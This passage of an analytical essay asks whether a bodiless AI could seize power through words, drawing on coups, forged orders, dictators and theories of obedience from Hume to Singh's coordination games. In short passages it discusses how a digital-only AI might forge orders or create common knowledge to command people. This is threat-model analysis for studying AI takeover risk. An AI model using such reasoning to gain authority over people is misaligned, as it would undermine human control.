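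An outsider has no such company behind it. Strangers have got into organisations remotely, but usually near the bottom. North Korean IT workers, for example, have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. They needed accomplices in the United States to receive the company laptops and keep them running. They gained wages and access to company systems, which can do real damage, but they were hired to take instructions. Managers at Microsoft, HCL and Tempo could give instructions from home because their employers had already appointed them.

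## Did conquerors and dictators rule through words?

Most conquerors and dictators had no employer to appoint them, and they had enemies who wanted to kill or imprison them. This makes them a harder test than office managers for whether large-scale power works through words (premise 1) and whether it matters who sends those words (premise 3).

Historians can't run experiments, but they can learn by comparing similar cases, such as a speaker who fails in one decade and succeeds in the next, or soldiers who believe one letter from an absent ruler and reject another.

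### Speakers and organisers

Hitler's career is a test of Scott Alexander's claim that he took over much of a continent through oratory, because his skill as a speaker changed much less than his success did. In November 1923 he burst into a Munich beer hall with armed followers, and witnesses recalled that he won over a hostile crowd within minutes. The next day he marched into the city centre, the Bavarian police opened fire, and the coup collapsed. His party got 2.6% of the vote in the 1928 election and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work.

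*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), by the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert, compares how the vote changed in places where Hitler spoke and in similar places where he didn't, across five national elections. Hitler's speeches made almost no difference, except before the presidential run-off of 1932. This method would miss any effect that reached the whole country at once, for instance through newspapers. It also leaves out his influence on party members, who raised money and fought opponents in the streets.

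By the end of 1932 the Nazi Party had about 400,000 stormtroopers, four times as many men as the Treaty of Versailles allowed in the German army. But Hitler became chancellor because President Hindenburg appointed him, on the advice of conservative politicians who expected to control him. The new government put the Prussian police under Hitler's colleague Hermann Göring. When parliament voted in March 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, stormtroopers lined the hall.

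Stalin is better evidence that a dictator can do without oratory. He spoke quietly and with a strong Georgian accent, while his rival Leon Trotsky was a famous speaker who had built the Red Army. But from 1922 Stalin ran the office that assigned Communist Party officials to their posts. Provincial secretaries who owed him their jobs helped choose the congress delegates who elected the party's leaders. Trotsky lost and went into exile.

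Lenin's last letters show how little a leader's words may count once he can't enforce them. Half paralysed by strokes, he dictated a note in January 1923 urging his colleagues to remove Stalin from his post. Party leaders read it to congress delegates the following year, after Lenin's death, and Stalin kept his post. The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated the note, but the delegates believed he had and still did not act on it.

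By 1937 Stalin could have people killed by signing his name. He and a few colleagues approved lists naming more than 40,000 people in all, and the secret police shot most of them. But Stalin had spent 15 years choosing officials who would act on his signature.

### Commanders who had to be seen

Alexander the Great led cavalry charges himself, and his army worried when it could not see him. In 325 BCE an arrow pierced his chest while he was storming a town in what is now Pakistan, and a rumour reached the main camp that he was dead. The Greek historian Arrian writes that Alexander sent a letter saying he was alive and would come soon, but most of the soldiers thought his generals had forged it. He then travelled to the camp by boat, and the men cheered only when he raised a hand to them. Arrian wrote more than four centuries later, but he drew on accounts by two men who had served with Alexander.

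Alexander's presence did not guarantee obedience either. The year before, at the river Hyphasis, the same army had refused to go further into India. Alexander argued with his officers face to face, sulked in his tent and then turned back.

Genghis Khan also fought in person while he was uniting the Mongols, and nearly died of an arrow wound in the neck. This account comes from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, which an unknown author wrote for the ruling family after his death, so it may flatter him. Once he had an army that accepted him, he could send parts of it far away. In 1217 he left the war in northern China to his general Muqali, and a few years later two other generals took a force around the Caspian Sea. His presence seems to have mattered most while he was still winning followers.

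### A false edict and a false captain

Unlike Alexander's soldiers, who rejected a genuine letter, a Chinese prince is supposed to have obeyed a forged one. According to the court historian Sima Qian, the First Emperor of China died on a journey in 210 BCE, and a eunuch, the chancellor and a younger son kept his death secret. Officials went on bringing business to the emperor's closed carriage, where a eunuch approved it in his name. The conspirators then sent a forged edict to the northern frontier ordering the eldest son, Fusu, and the general Meng Tian to kill themselves.

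Fusu obeyed. Meng Tian, who commanded a very large army, suspected a trick and asked for confirmation, according to Sima Qian's *Biographies of Meng Tian* (the Chinese Text Project's translation of the chapter title). But he did not turn his army against the messengers, who locked him up, and he later died in prison.

If the story is true, an order forged in a dead emperor's name was enough to bring about the death of the heir to his empire. The evidence is weak, though. Sima Qian finished his history in 91 BCE (China Books Review, 2025), more than a century after the events. Tong (2021) argues in *Framing the Qin collapse* that Sima Qian or his father heavily edited their sources to make a consistent account of the dynasty's fall, and worked their own ideology into it. In a bamboo manuscript now at Peking University, the dying emperor approves the younger son as his heir, which would mean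 the conspirators had nothing to forge.

The case of the false captain of Köpenick is much better documented. On 16 October 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, appeared in Berlin wearing a captain's uniform. *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism* (Schneider, 2024) describes how he stopped two groups of soldiers returning from guard duty, claimed to be acting on the Kaiser's instructions, and ordered ten of them to come with him to the town of Köpenick. There they arrested the mayor. Voigt also got passing policemen to cordon off the area, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Captain of Köpenick*. He left with the contents of the town treasury, which The Irish Times' *From cobbler to celebrity* puts at 3,557 marks and 45 pfennigs.

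None of the soldiers knew Voigt. They obeyed him because of his uniform, which he had bought at a pawnshop, according to the 1908 newspaper report *Released from Prison* (Papers Past). They would hardly have followed a shoemaker who gave the same orders in his working clothes, so the case counts against premise 3 in its simplest form. It also shows that an impostor with no authority of his own can use someone else's. Voigt did so for an afternoon, and the police arrested him ten days later after a fellow criminal informed on him. The forgers of 210 BCE needed their deception to last only until Fusu was dead.

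### A coup by teleprinter

In July 1944, German officers tried to take over the state largely by sending orders by teleprinter, a machine that types out messages sent from elsewhere. Claus von Stauffenberg, chief of staff of the army's reserve forces, left a bomb in Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin believing it had killed Hitler. Meanwhile, his fellow conspirators began sending orders under Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down unrest at home.

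The conspirators opened their main message by announcing that Hitler was dead. They claimed that party leaders far from the front were trying to seize power, declared martial law, and placed the army, the police and the Nazi Party under Field Marshal von Witzleben. *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, published by German History in Documents and Images, gives the text in English. Witzleben no longer had a command. As Jander explains in *Coup by Teleprinter* (2019), the conspirators hoped that his old rank would give him enough authority.

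Some recipients obeyed. Major Otto Ernst Remer, a fanatical Nazi who knew nothing of the plot, sent his guard battalion to seal off the government quarter in Berlin because the city commandant had ordered it. In Paris, the conspirators had the leading SS officers arrested. But according to Heinemann (2020), in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, decoding the messages took time, and in most military districts they arrived together with a radio report that Hitler had survived. Most district commanders avoided committing themselves.

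Remer's aide became suspicious and took him to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who put him through to Hitler on the telephone. Hitler gave him command of all the troops in Berlin, and Remer promised to crush the coup. In the popular version, Hitler begins by asking whether Remer recognises his voice, but the exact words are uncertain. Heinemann notes that the standard account of Remer's movements relies on later witness statements and on the memoirs of his aide, who still wrote as a Nazi.

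The call also did less to end the coup than people often think. Hitler and Remer spoke at about seven in the evening, but Remer's first soldiers did not reach the conspirators' headquarters, a ten-minute walk away, until shortly before midnight. By then, staff officers in the building had overpowered the conspirators. They had heard radio reports that contradicted their chief, General Olbricht, and at about nine they asked him what was going on. When his answers did not convince them, they fetched weapons. Some of these officers had worked with the conspirators for years and still turned against them.

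The conspirators had locked up General Fromm, the commander of the reserve army, but he then took charge and had four of them shot. Hitler's headquarters had already sent word that Heinrich Himmler was replacing Fromm and that nobody should carry out Fromm's orders. The soldiers in the courtyard, who may not have heard this, obeyed the general in front of them. For at least an hour, Hitler's message was no more effective than the conspirators' had been.

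After the July 20 plot, Hitler spoke on the radio at about one in the morning. WW2 on Deadline's *The July 20 plot on Hitler's life* (2020) quotes his first reason for speaking as "that you shall hear my voice". Millions of Germans knew that voice, and soldiers had sworn an oath to him personally. Jander criticises the conspirators for trusting too much that people would obey orders. Some recipients did obey the conspirators' orders, as long as they believed that Hitler was dead.

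### Rulers against rebels

Rulers have also stopped coups by speaking from a distance. In April 1961 four retired French generals used paratroopers to take over Algiers, hoping to keep Algeria French. President de Gaulle, himself a general, put on his uniform and spoke on television and radio from Paris. He forbade all French people, and soldiers above all, to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with rebel officers. The revolt collapsed within three days.

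People later called this the victory of the transistors, which probably overstates the radios' role. Several senior commanders had refused to join before de Gaulle spoke. Still, his instruction from across the Mediterranean helped defeat officers who were in the same barracks as the conscripts. De Gaulle was the elected president and the rebel leaders were retired, so the conscripts had a strong reason to follow him rather than them.

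In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo and murdered several political leaders. Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that the army's leaders were divided at first and that some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels. The emperor then ordered his generals to put the revolt down. He did not need to go near the rebels, who regarded his authority as divine and claimed to be saving him from bad advisers. But he backed up his order by telling the generals that if they did nothing, he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself.

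### Making victory look certain

Stories like these are easy to cherry-pick. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies coups more systematically. He examines 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Such counts depend on how a coup is defined. For example, Powell and Thyne (2011) include attempts by civilian members of the state elite, which some other researchers leave out.

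Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. He bases this on interviews with officers in Ghana, who mostly told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers out of a civil war.

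A simplified version of the game shows why announcements could matter so much. Suppose that an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability $q$. He loses $c$ if he backs a coup that fails and $d$ if he opposes one that succeeds. He should back it when the first expected loss is smaller than the second:

$$(1-q)\,c < q\,d, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

His choice doesn't depend on whether he likes the government. If the losses are equal, he joins once success seems more likely than not. If failed plotters are shot and defeated loyalists are only retired early, so that $c$ is three times $d$, he waits until $q$ is above 75%.

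The other officers are making the same calculation, and the coup's real chances depend on what they decide. An announcement that everyone hears, and knows everyone else has heard, can therefore become true. This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh argues that they should spend little time justifying themselves and should say that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them. He calls this "making a fact".

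Not just anyone can do this, because an announcement helps only if it raises $q$, and its effect on listeners depends partly on who is speaking. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant, Samuel Arthur, captured the radio station in Accra with about 120 men and announced a change of government, but his coup failed the same day. In Singh's data, coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers.

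This pattern fits his theory but doesn't prove it. In a review also called *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that the statistical case rests on only two factors, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals are more believable, but they may also have more troops. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out cases where ideology mattered, including the German plot and the Tokyo revolt. To judge who would win, German officers had to consider whether soldiers would act against Hitler while he lived. Ideology may therefore affect what officers expect others to do, even if each only wants to be on the winning side.

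### Turkey in 2016

A coup attempt in Turkey tested Singh's theory two years after his book came out. At about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016, rebel soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul while fighter jets flew low over Ankara. The rebels seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce that they had taken over. Shortly after midnight, President Erdoğan, who was on holiday, appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera. He asked people to go out into the squares and take back Istanbul's airport, and by morning the coup had failed.

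Much had happened before Erdoğan made the call, which is often cited as an example of power through a screen. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, report that in one district of Ankara the governing party had reached 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour of the first news. In a later survey in Istanbul, 57% of those who had gone out before the call were party members. After the call, religious officials told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer of defiance over their loudspeakers. Local authorities parked trucks and diggers across roads and barracks gates. The party had about 10 million members and had been holding weekly neighbourhood meetings for years. Few people with a telephone have a similar organisation to call on.

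Armed people were also divided over the coup. The chief of the general staff and the other top commanders refused to join, and most of the armed forces stayed out of it. The police fought it, and 62 of them died, along with 173 civilians and five soldiers on the government's side. A CNN Türk journalist quoted in Informed Comment (2017) says that when rebel soldiers reached the channel's studios, staff resisted with help from the police. Some people suspect that Erdoğan staged the coup, but a reply in Small Wars Journal (2025) notes that forecasters had ranked Turkey 11th in the world for the risk of a failed coup that year, and that leaders often exploit coups they did not stage.

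Orbach thinks the case shows that Singh gave too much weight to the single broadcast and too little to civilians. Singh had written, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), that "the dynamics of a coup attempt are almost entirely internal to the military". In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh blamed the failure on bad execution. He said the rebels had left other channels on the air and issued an anonymous statement, when a general who showed his face would have convinced people that he expected to win. Someone who believes that success depends on looking certain to win can always find something unconvincing about the losers, so this kind of explanation is risky. But the advice about names and faces does follow from the theory, and it fits the earlier cases.

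In the revised preface to *Coup d'État*, his handbook first published in 1968, Edward Luttwak accepts that seizing the radio station achieves little now that there are many channels and social media. He adds that a coup still needs "guns as an aid to persuasion". The Turkish army tried persuasion alone in 2007, when it posted a statement on its website, an episode that the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* calls an "e-coup". The generals objected to the governing party's candidate for president. The government held an early election, won it and made its candidate president anyway. Everyone knew the statement came from an army with tanks, but by then the government did not expect the army to use them.

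### Rulers whose orders nobody carried out

A ruler can also lose power while he continues to speak. António de Oliveira Salazar had governed Portugal for 36 years when a stroke disabled him in September 1968, and the president appointed Marcelo Caetano to replace him. Salazar recovered enough to hold conversations, but by most accounts the people around him never told him that he had lost his post. Ministers reportedly visited him, listened to his instructions and did not carry them out. In 1969 he gave an interview to the French newspaper *L'Aurore* and talked as if he still led the government.

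The interview is on record, but the evidence for the pretend cabinet meetings is mostly anecdotal, and the evidence that a newspaper printed a special edition just for him is weaker still. If the main story is right, Salazar still had a body, a voice and visitors who behaved like subordinates, but he had lost his power as dictator because officials, soldiers and policemen no longer acted on what he said.

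The last Merovingian kings of the Franks supposedly spent about a century in this position. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard describes a king who sat on his throne with long hair and a flowing beard and gave ambassadors answers his officials had taught him. The mayor of the palace, his chief official, ran the kingdom and led the army. In 751 the mayor Pippin, Charlemagne's father, sent the last of these kings to a monastery and took the crown.

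Einhard served the family that had replaced the Merovingians, so he had a motive to make the Merovingians look useless. Surviving court judgments show that one of their later kings, Childebert III, ruled against the mayor of the palace in a dispute over tolls. Their power probably declined later and less completely than Einhard claims. But Pippin could depose a king who was physically present and had the better hereditary claim, because by then the kingdom's armed men were used to following Pippin's family.

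Having a body did not help Salazar or the Merovingians hold power. Stalin, de Gaulle and Erdoğan got armed people to act from far away, and commanders often did not need to be with the people they were ordering. But in every case, some armed people had to accept that the order came from someone they should follow, or at least stand aside for those who did. These cases are all struggles over armies and states, so they don't show that a merchant or a blackmailer needs the same acceptance.

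A digital-only AI could forge an order without a uniform like Voigt's. Its main difficulty would be that the person whose authority it was using might contradict the order. The First Emperor was dead and could not contradict the edict, but Hitler was alive and could reject false orders by telephone.

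## Why do people obey an order?

A president can order ten thousand soldiers into the streets, but he could drag only one or two of them there himself. In about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie, a Frenchman in his late teens, asked how one man can rule a nation. The tyrant has "only two eyes, only two hands, only one body", he wrote in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, so the eyes that spy on his subjects and the arms that beat them must be the subjects' own. La Boétie argued that they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him if they stopped serving him.

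La Boétie asked why a million people would obey one man. He saw no mystery in a defeated city obeying an army, or in ten men fearing one man. He thought habit was part of the answer, because the first generation gives in to force and its children grow up knowing nothing else. He also wrote that Assyrian kings rarely showed themselves, so whole nations feared a master they had never seen. That story goes back to Greek legend. Real Assyrian kings led armies and covered their palace walls with carvings of themselves, so they are a poor precedent for a ruler without a body.

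Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that all government rests on opinion, because the governed always have more force than their governors. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers he used to control them, "like men, by their opinion". People obey because they think the government is useful, or because they think it has a right to rule and to protect property. Hume accepted that fear, greed and affection matter too, but only once some authority exists. People don't expect favours from a man with no prospect of office. A tyrant's own bodily force doesn't reach far, so any further power he has must come from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others".

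That last phrase allows for a soldier who thinks the sultan has no right to command him but assumes that his comrades disagree and will seize him if he refuses.

Opinion also limits which orders people will obey. In *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume observed that the sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax. The king of France could tax as he pleased, but would have found it dangerous to try to take individuals' lives and fortunes.

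### Positions that others recognise

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) distinguished three grounds on which people accept that someone has a right to command them. Under traditional authority, people obey a patriarch or prince because their ancestors did. Under charismatic authority, they obey a prophet or war leader because they are devoted to him and believe in his extraordinary gifts. Under legal authority, they obey an official because valid rules give his office the power to issue the order. Real rulers usually combine these grounds.

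Legal authority depends least on the individual. A tax inspector's letter has the same effect whichever inspector signs it, so a successor can take over when one retires, but a prophet's followers may not accept a successor.

Weber thought that a ruler needs more than people's belief in his rights. He wrote that fear and hope also move people to obey, and that a ruler's staff serve him for pay and honour. He called the staff's fear of losing these the final basis of their solidarity with the ruler. But an official can fear losing his salary only if he expects the ruler to still be able to pay it.

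The philosopher John Searle tried to explain what a position such as tax inspector consists of. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall keeps strangers out because they can't climb it. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over. The line still keeps strangers out, but only because everyone accepts it as a boundary they may not cross.

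Searle calls an office such as the presidency a status function, with the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in a given country, and a certain woman counts as the president of a republic. Her office gives her rights and gives other people duties, and it exists only as long as enough people collectively accept it. Acceptance in Searle's sense does not require approval, so people who grumble about the president but go along with her orders also help keep the office in existence.

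Searle argues that even a president with an army needs people's acceptance, because an army is itself made up of status functions. Guns are of little use to a ruler unless the people holding them cooperate, and to cooperate they have to recognise one another as sergeants and colonels.

The formula fits some cases badly. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that a company can exist without any physical object that counts as the company. Searle later agreed, but replied that a company's powers still come down to what particular people, such as its directors and shareholders, may do. On his account, a status can exist without a body, but only if people accept it. A program could not become a colonel by announcing that it was one. Wilhelm Voigt did not become a captain when he put on the uniform, because the soldiers who followed him to Köpenick accepted the authority of the rank but were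 mistaken in thinking he held it.

### What happens when people stop obeying

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that most writers confuse power with violence. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1969) defines power as people's ability to act together. Power belongs to a group, and a person is "in power" only while the group lets him act in its name. Violence depends on weapons, so a robber with a gun can get instant obedience from a stranger. Arendt's definition is narrower than the everyday one, since most people would say the robber has some power over his victim.

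Arendt draws her evidence from revolutions. Governments always have far better weapons than rebels, yet revolutions sometimes succeed. She argues that the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use the weapons. She notes that in Hungary in 1956, arms changed hands within a few hours. She also describes a much smaller refusal to obey, in New York. When the doors on a subway train jammed, staff told the passengers to get off and they refused. The line shut down for four hours, which held up more than 50,000 people.

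Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned this kind of analysis into advice for protest movements. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who will help him, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions. All six depend on cooperation, and even sanctions require somebody to make the arrests. *Social Power and Political Freedom* repeats La Boétie's observation about the tyrant's body almost exactly. If a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else, he must get it from other people, and they can withhold it.

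Sharp called the institutions that supply these sources a regime's "pillars of support". The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC) uses his definition in a training exercise, *Pillars of Support* (2019), which points out that without these institutions rulers could not collect taxes, run trains "or even milk a cow". Commons Library's guide for campaigners, also titled *Pillars of Support*, lists the military, police, civil servants, business leaders, religious institutions and media among the usual pillars. It compares a regime that loses enough of them to a building that collapses.

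The comparison doesn't quite fit Sharp's account, in which a ruler weakens roughly in proportion to the support people withdraw. A building may stand almost unchanged until it falls, and many regimes have done the same. Sharp's account also leaves open why people who dislike a ruler keep supplying him with what he needs.

### A game in which everyone watches everyone else

Game theorists answer both questions with the kind of coordination game that Naunihal Singh uses to explain coups. The same kind of game applies just as well to routine orders.

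Suppose that a president orders his officers to clear a square. Obeying costs each officer 4, in danger and bad conscience. Disobeying costs him 10 if all the other officers obey, because they will arrest and punish him, and proportionately less if fewer of them do. Let $p$ be the share of the others who obey. He should obey if

$$10p > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4.$$

If an officer expects everyone else to obey, he would lose 10 by disobeying, so he obeys. If he expects nobody else to obey, he loses nothing by disobeying and stays in barracks. Both outcomes are stable because, once everyone expects one of them, no officer can do better by acting differently on his own. If exactly 40% of the others obey, he is indifferent, but this balance is unstable because a few changes of mind lead everyone to obey or everyone to disobey.

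If nobody obeyed, the officers would all be better off, since each would lose 0 instead of 4. They may all know this and still clear the square, because each is afraid of the rest. La Boétie was therefore right that a nation could free itself by ceasing to serve, but wrong to suggest that this takes only an act of will, because many people have to stop serving at about the same time.

The game also shows why support can vanish suddenly. If 30% of the officers refuse, the others still face a penalty of about 7 for joining them, so they go on obeying. Those who refused then have good reason to give in, and the president loses very little. If 65% refuse, the penalty falls to about 3.5, which is less than what officers lose by obeying, so the rest refuse too and the president has no support left.

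A ruler can make obedience more secure by threatening worse punishments. If the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, an officer obeys as soon as he expects more than 20% of the others to. But if he expects none of them to obey, even a penalty of a million gives him no reason to obey, because nobody will carry it out. Hume likewise argued that a tyrant's own physical strength gives him little power over others.

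This would change if the president could punish people without help. If each officer lost at least 5 by disobeying, even when none of his colleagues obeyed, they would all obey, whatever they expected of one another. A man with a pistol can punish the few people in front of him this way, and Arendt thought robot soldiers might one day let one man do it to everybody.

### Why announcements work

Suppose the officers expect only 30% of their colleagues to obey, so none of them obeys. The president then goes on television, and they raise their estimate to 50%. They now expect to lose 5 by disobeying, so they all obey, even though none of them has changed his opinion of the president.

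A private message with the same content may not do this. Suppose the president sends each officer a sealed letter, but only 30% arrive. An officer who receives one and knows this can expect at most 30% of the others to act on theirs, so he does nothing. If 90% arrive, he might obey, but only if he thinks the other recipients will, and they are wondering the same about him. The broadcast makes the order common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, and so on.

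The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies serve partly to create common knowledge. At a coronation, each spectator sees the king and sees that the rest of the crowd sees him too. Chwe thinks this is also why people often build meeting places where they face each other in a circle.

Publicity can also bring down a ruler. On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for 24 years, spoke at a mass rally in Bucharest, and state television broadcast it live. Part of the crowd began to jeer, and viewers across the country saw him falter. Many Romanians had hated him for years, but now they knew that others did too, and that everyone watching had seen the same thing. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter.

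Exchanging private messages is a poor way to create common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two players who want to act together and confirm their plan by email, when each message has a small chance of getting lost. Whoever sent the last confirmation can't be sure that it arrived. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational players may then never risk acting, however many confirmations they exchange. He considered this paradoxical, because real people would surely act after a few. In practice, a group message mostly avoids the problem if all the members can see who else received it. So a digital-only AI could create common knowledge without addressing a crowd in person, but it would need a channel that people already watch and know that others watch.

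### Laws and leaders as signals

Kaushik Basu, an economist, applies this reasoning to law in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). Economists had usually assumed that a law works by changing what people gain or lose, for instance by putting a fine on speeding. Basu objects that police officers and judges also choose how to act. Officers could already stop fast drivers, or ignore them, before the law was written. If we count everyone who enforces the law as a player, passing it leaves the game the same and can change only what the players expect of one another. A law can therefore bring about only behaviour that could have been stable without it.

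A 2005 experiment by Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler gives some support to this view, though the stakes were small. Pairs of people played a game like two drivers meeting at a crossing, where each would rather go first but the worst result is that both go. A message recommending one of the two stable outcomes made that outcome more likely, although nobody enforced it. This happened even when the message obviously came from a random spinner, which had no authority. A human speaker had significantly more influence than the spinner only if the experimenters had chosen the speaker on merit.

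Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast describe a legal order without police. In *What Is Law?* (2012), they model a seller who may cheat two buyers. Neither buyer can deter him alone, but they can if both stop buying from him. But they may disagree about what counts as cheating. An institution can solve this by classifying acts as wrongful or not, so that both buyers boycott the seller at the same times. For the buyers to go along, its rulings have to be public, clear and stable, and close enough to each buyer's own idea of right and wrong to make a boycott worthwhile. Medieval Iceland came fairly close to this. It had no king or police, and an official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law from memory at each summer's assembly. People who won their lawsuits had to enforce the judgments themselves, with help from their allies.

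The institution in this model only issues statements. It has power because the buyers treat its statements, rather than a rival's, as the signal to act. An identical ruling from someone they did not recognise would therefore have no effect.

Another economist, Roger Myerson, considers how a leader gets followers to begin with. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), a leader recruits supporters by promising rewards if he wins, but once he has won, he is tempted to break his promise. If his supporters have no contact with one another, he can cheat them one at a time, and because they foresee this, few of them join. He can recruit more people by gathering them into a court or council that would bring him down if he cheated any of them. A leader may therefore need to make himself easier to remove to gain power. A sender of anonymous messages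 would find it hard to make promises credible in this way, because supporters who never meet can't easily share what they know or punish the sender.

### Is it really consent?

Critics object that theories like Sharp's make obedience sound far too voluntary. Hume thought that one man's natural force could never subject multitudes to him, but he did not believe that subjects had agreed to be governed. In *Of the Original Contract*, he wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't simply leave the country. He argued that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

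Brian Martin, a social scientist sympathetic to nonviolent action, made a related criticism in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989). Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, and assumes that subjects can decide to stop obeying. This fits a country under an unpopular dictator, but it fits capitalism or a bureaucracy less well, because most people there both give and take orders, and there is no single ruler to refuse. A clerk who dislikes how the economy works still needs her wages, and it isn't clear what she would withdraw her consent from. Kate McGuinness argued in 1993 that the theory also fails for women's subordination to men, because women who never had a real chance to refuse can't be said to have consented.

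Arendt thought that Gandhi's campaign of nonviolent resistance would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. Terror, in her view, works by isolating people. When anyone may be an informer, nobody can find out who else would resist. In the officers' game, this keeps each man's estimate of $p$ high even if most of his colleagues are secretly ready to refuse.

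Sharp partly answered this by arguing that people without independent organisations are usually incapable of resisting, because a ruler can deal with them "one by one". Unions, churches and towns that can act on their own make refusal possible, and rulers who want unlimited power try to destroy them. But here Sharp concedes a good deal to the critics, because subjects then can't simply choose to withdraw support. It is more accurate to say that rulers depend on cooperation, whatever the reasons for it. An officer who obeys because he is terrified of his colleagues is cooperating in this sense.

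Protest movements show that fear often fails to prevent resistance. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that both rates were lower for campaigns since 2010, at under 34% for nonviolent ones and 8% for violent ones. Counting only major campaigns also leaves out the protests that fear stopped before they grew. Even successful campaigns can harm the people who take part. According to a United States Institute of Peace review of research on nonviolent action, almost all the risks fall on activists on the front lines.

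### How few supporters a ruler needs

A ruler may also manage without most people's cooperation. Masters held slaves who far outnumbered them, which Arendt attributes to the masters' solidarity with one another. La Boétie had called a similar arrangement the secret of domination. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

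*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, offers a theory of why supporters stay loyal to a ruler. It calls the people whose support a ruler can't do without the winning coalition, and everyone who might belong to such a coalition the selectorate. Suppose a ruler needs 6 supporters from a selectorate of 600, and each place in the coalition is worth $1 million. A challenger can promise a supporter a place, but after winning he can choose any six people. The supporter has a 1% chance of being chosen, so the challenger's offer is worth about $10,000 to him, and the ruler can keep him loyal quite cheaply. If the coalition had to have 300 members, the chance would be 50%, and loyalty would cost much more.

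Mass refusal in Sudan brought down a ruler but left the military in power. Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled since 1989, protected himself by building up several rival security forces. After four months of mass protests, his generals removed him in April 2019. In June, security forces attacked a sit-in in Khartoum and killed more than a hundred people. The generals agreed to share power with civilians, then took full control in a coup in October 2021. The protests had made the ruling coalition give up its leader, but the armed men in it kept cooperating with one another.

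This is a serious objection to the claim that all rulers depend on the population at large, but it doesn't show that a ruler can do without willing helpers. Hume had already allowed that the sultan could drive most of his subjects by force if the Mamluks followed him. La Boétie remarked that Roman emperors' own archers killed more emperors than their guards saved. When the coalition is small, an outsider has fewer people to win over, but each of them has more to lose by changing sides.

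### What a speaker needs

People obey a command only if they recognise the speaker's position, or at least believe that those around them do. Salazar went on giving instructions after he had lost his position, and his ministers ignored them. The command also has to arrive through a channel that recipients trust. Alexander's soldiers accepted him as their king but still took his letter for a forgery. Recipients must also expect others to comply, or each will wait to see what the rest do.

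A commander's body can help to secure obedience, as when Alexander raised his hand to prove that he was alive. But the body is not itself a reason people obey, and other proofs may do as well. A digital signature, for example, is harder to forge than a wax seal, provided that recipients trust whoever issued the key.

But it is other people who recognise the position, run and vouch for the channel, and hold the expectations. This counts against premise 3, that words have the same effect whoever sends them, at least when the words are commands.

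People could also grant these things to a program, and experiments could test whether they would do so knowingly. For example, a haulage firm could send its drivers a memo telling them to take their routes and shifts from a program. The firm could cancel the arrangement with a second memo, as long as the drivers still expected one another to follow the firm and not the program.

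## Does physical force stand behind contracts, payments and property?

When a stranger books a courier online, the courier collects the parcel because he wants the money, not because he is obeying anyone. Such dealings are the best case for premise 3, that words and payments work the same whoever sends them. But the courier expects a remedy if the money doesn't arrive, and the customer expects one if the courier drives off with the parcel. Several legal thinkers have argued that these remedies ultimately depend on physical force.

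### Force in the background

Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Under this definition, states can also act without force, and others may use force as far as the state permits. Nightclub doormen, for example, may put a drunk out on the street. But a landlord usually has to ask the state to remove a tenant who stops paying.

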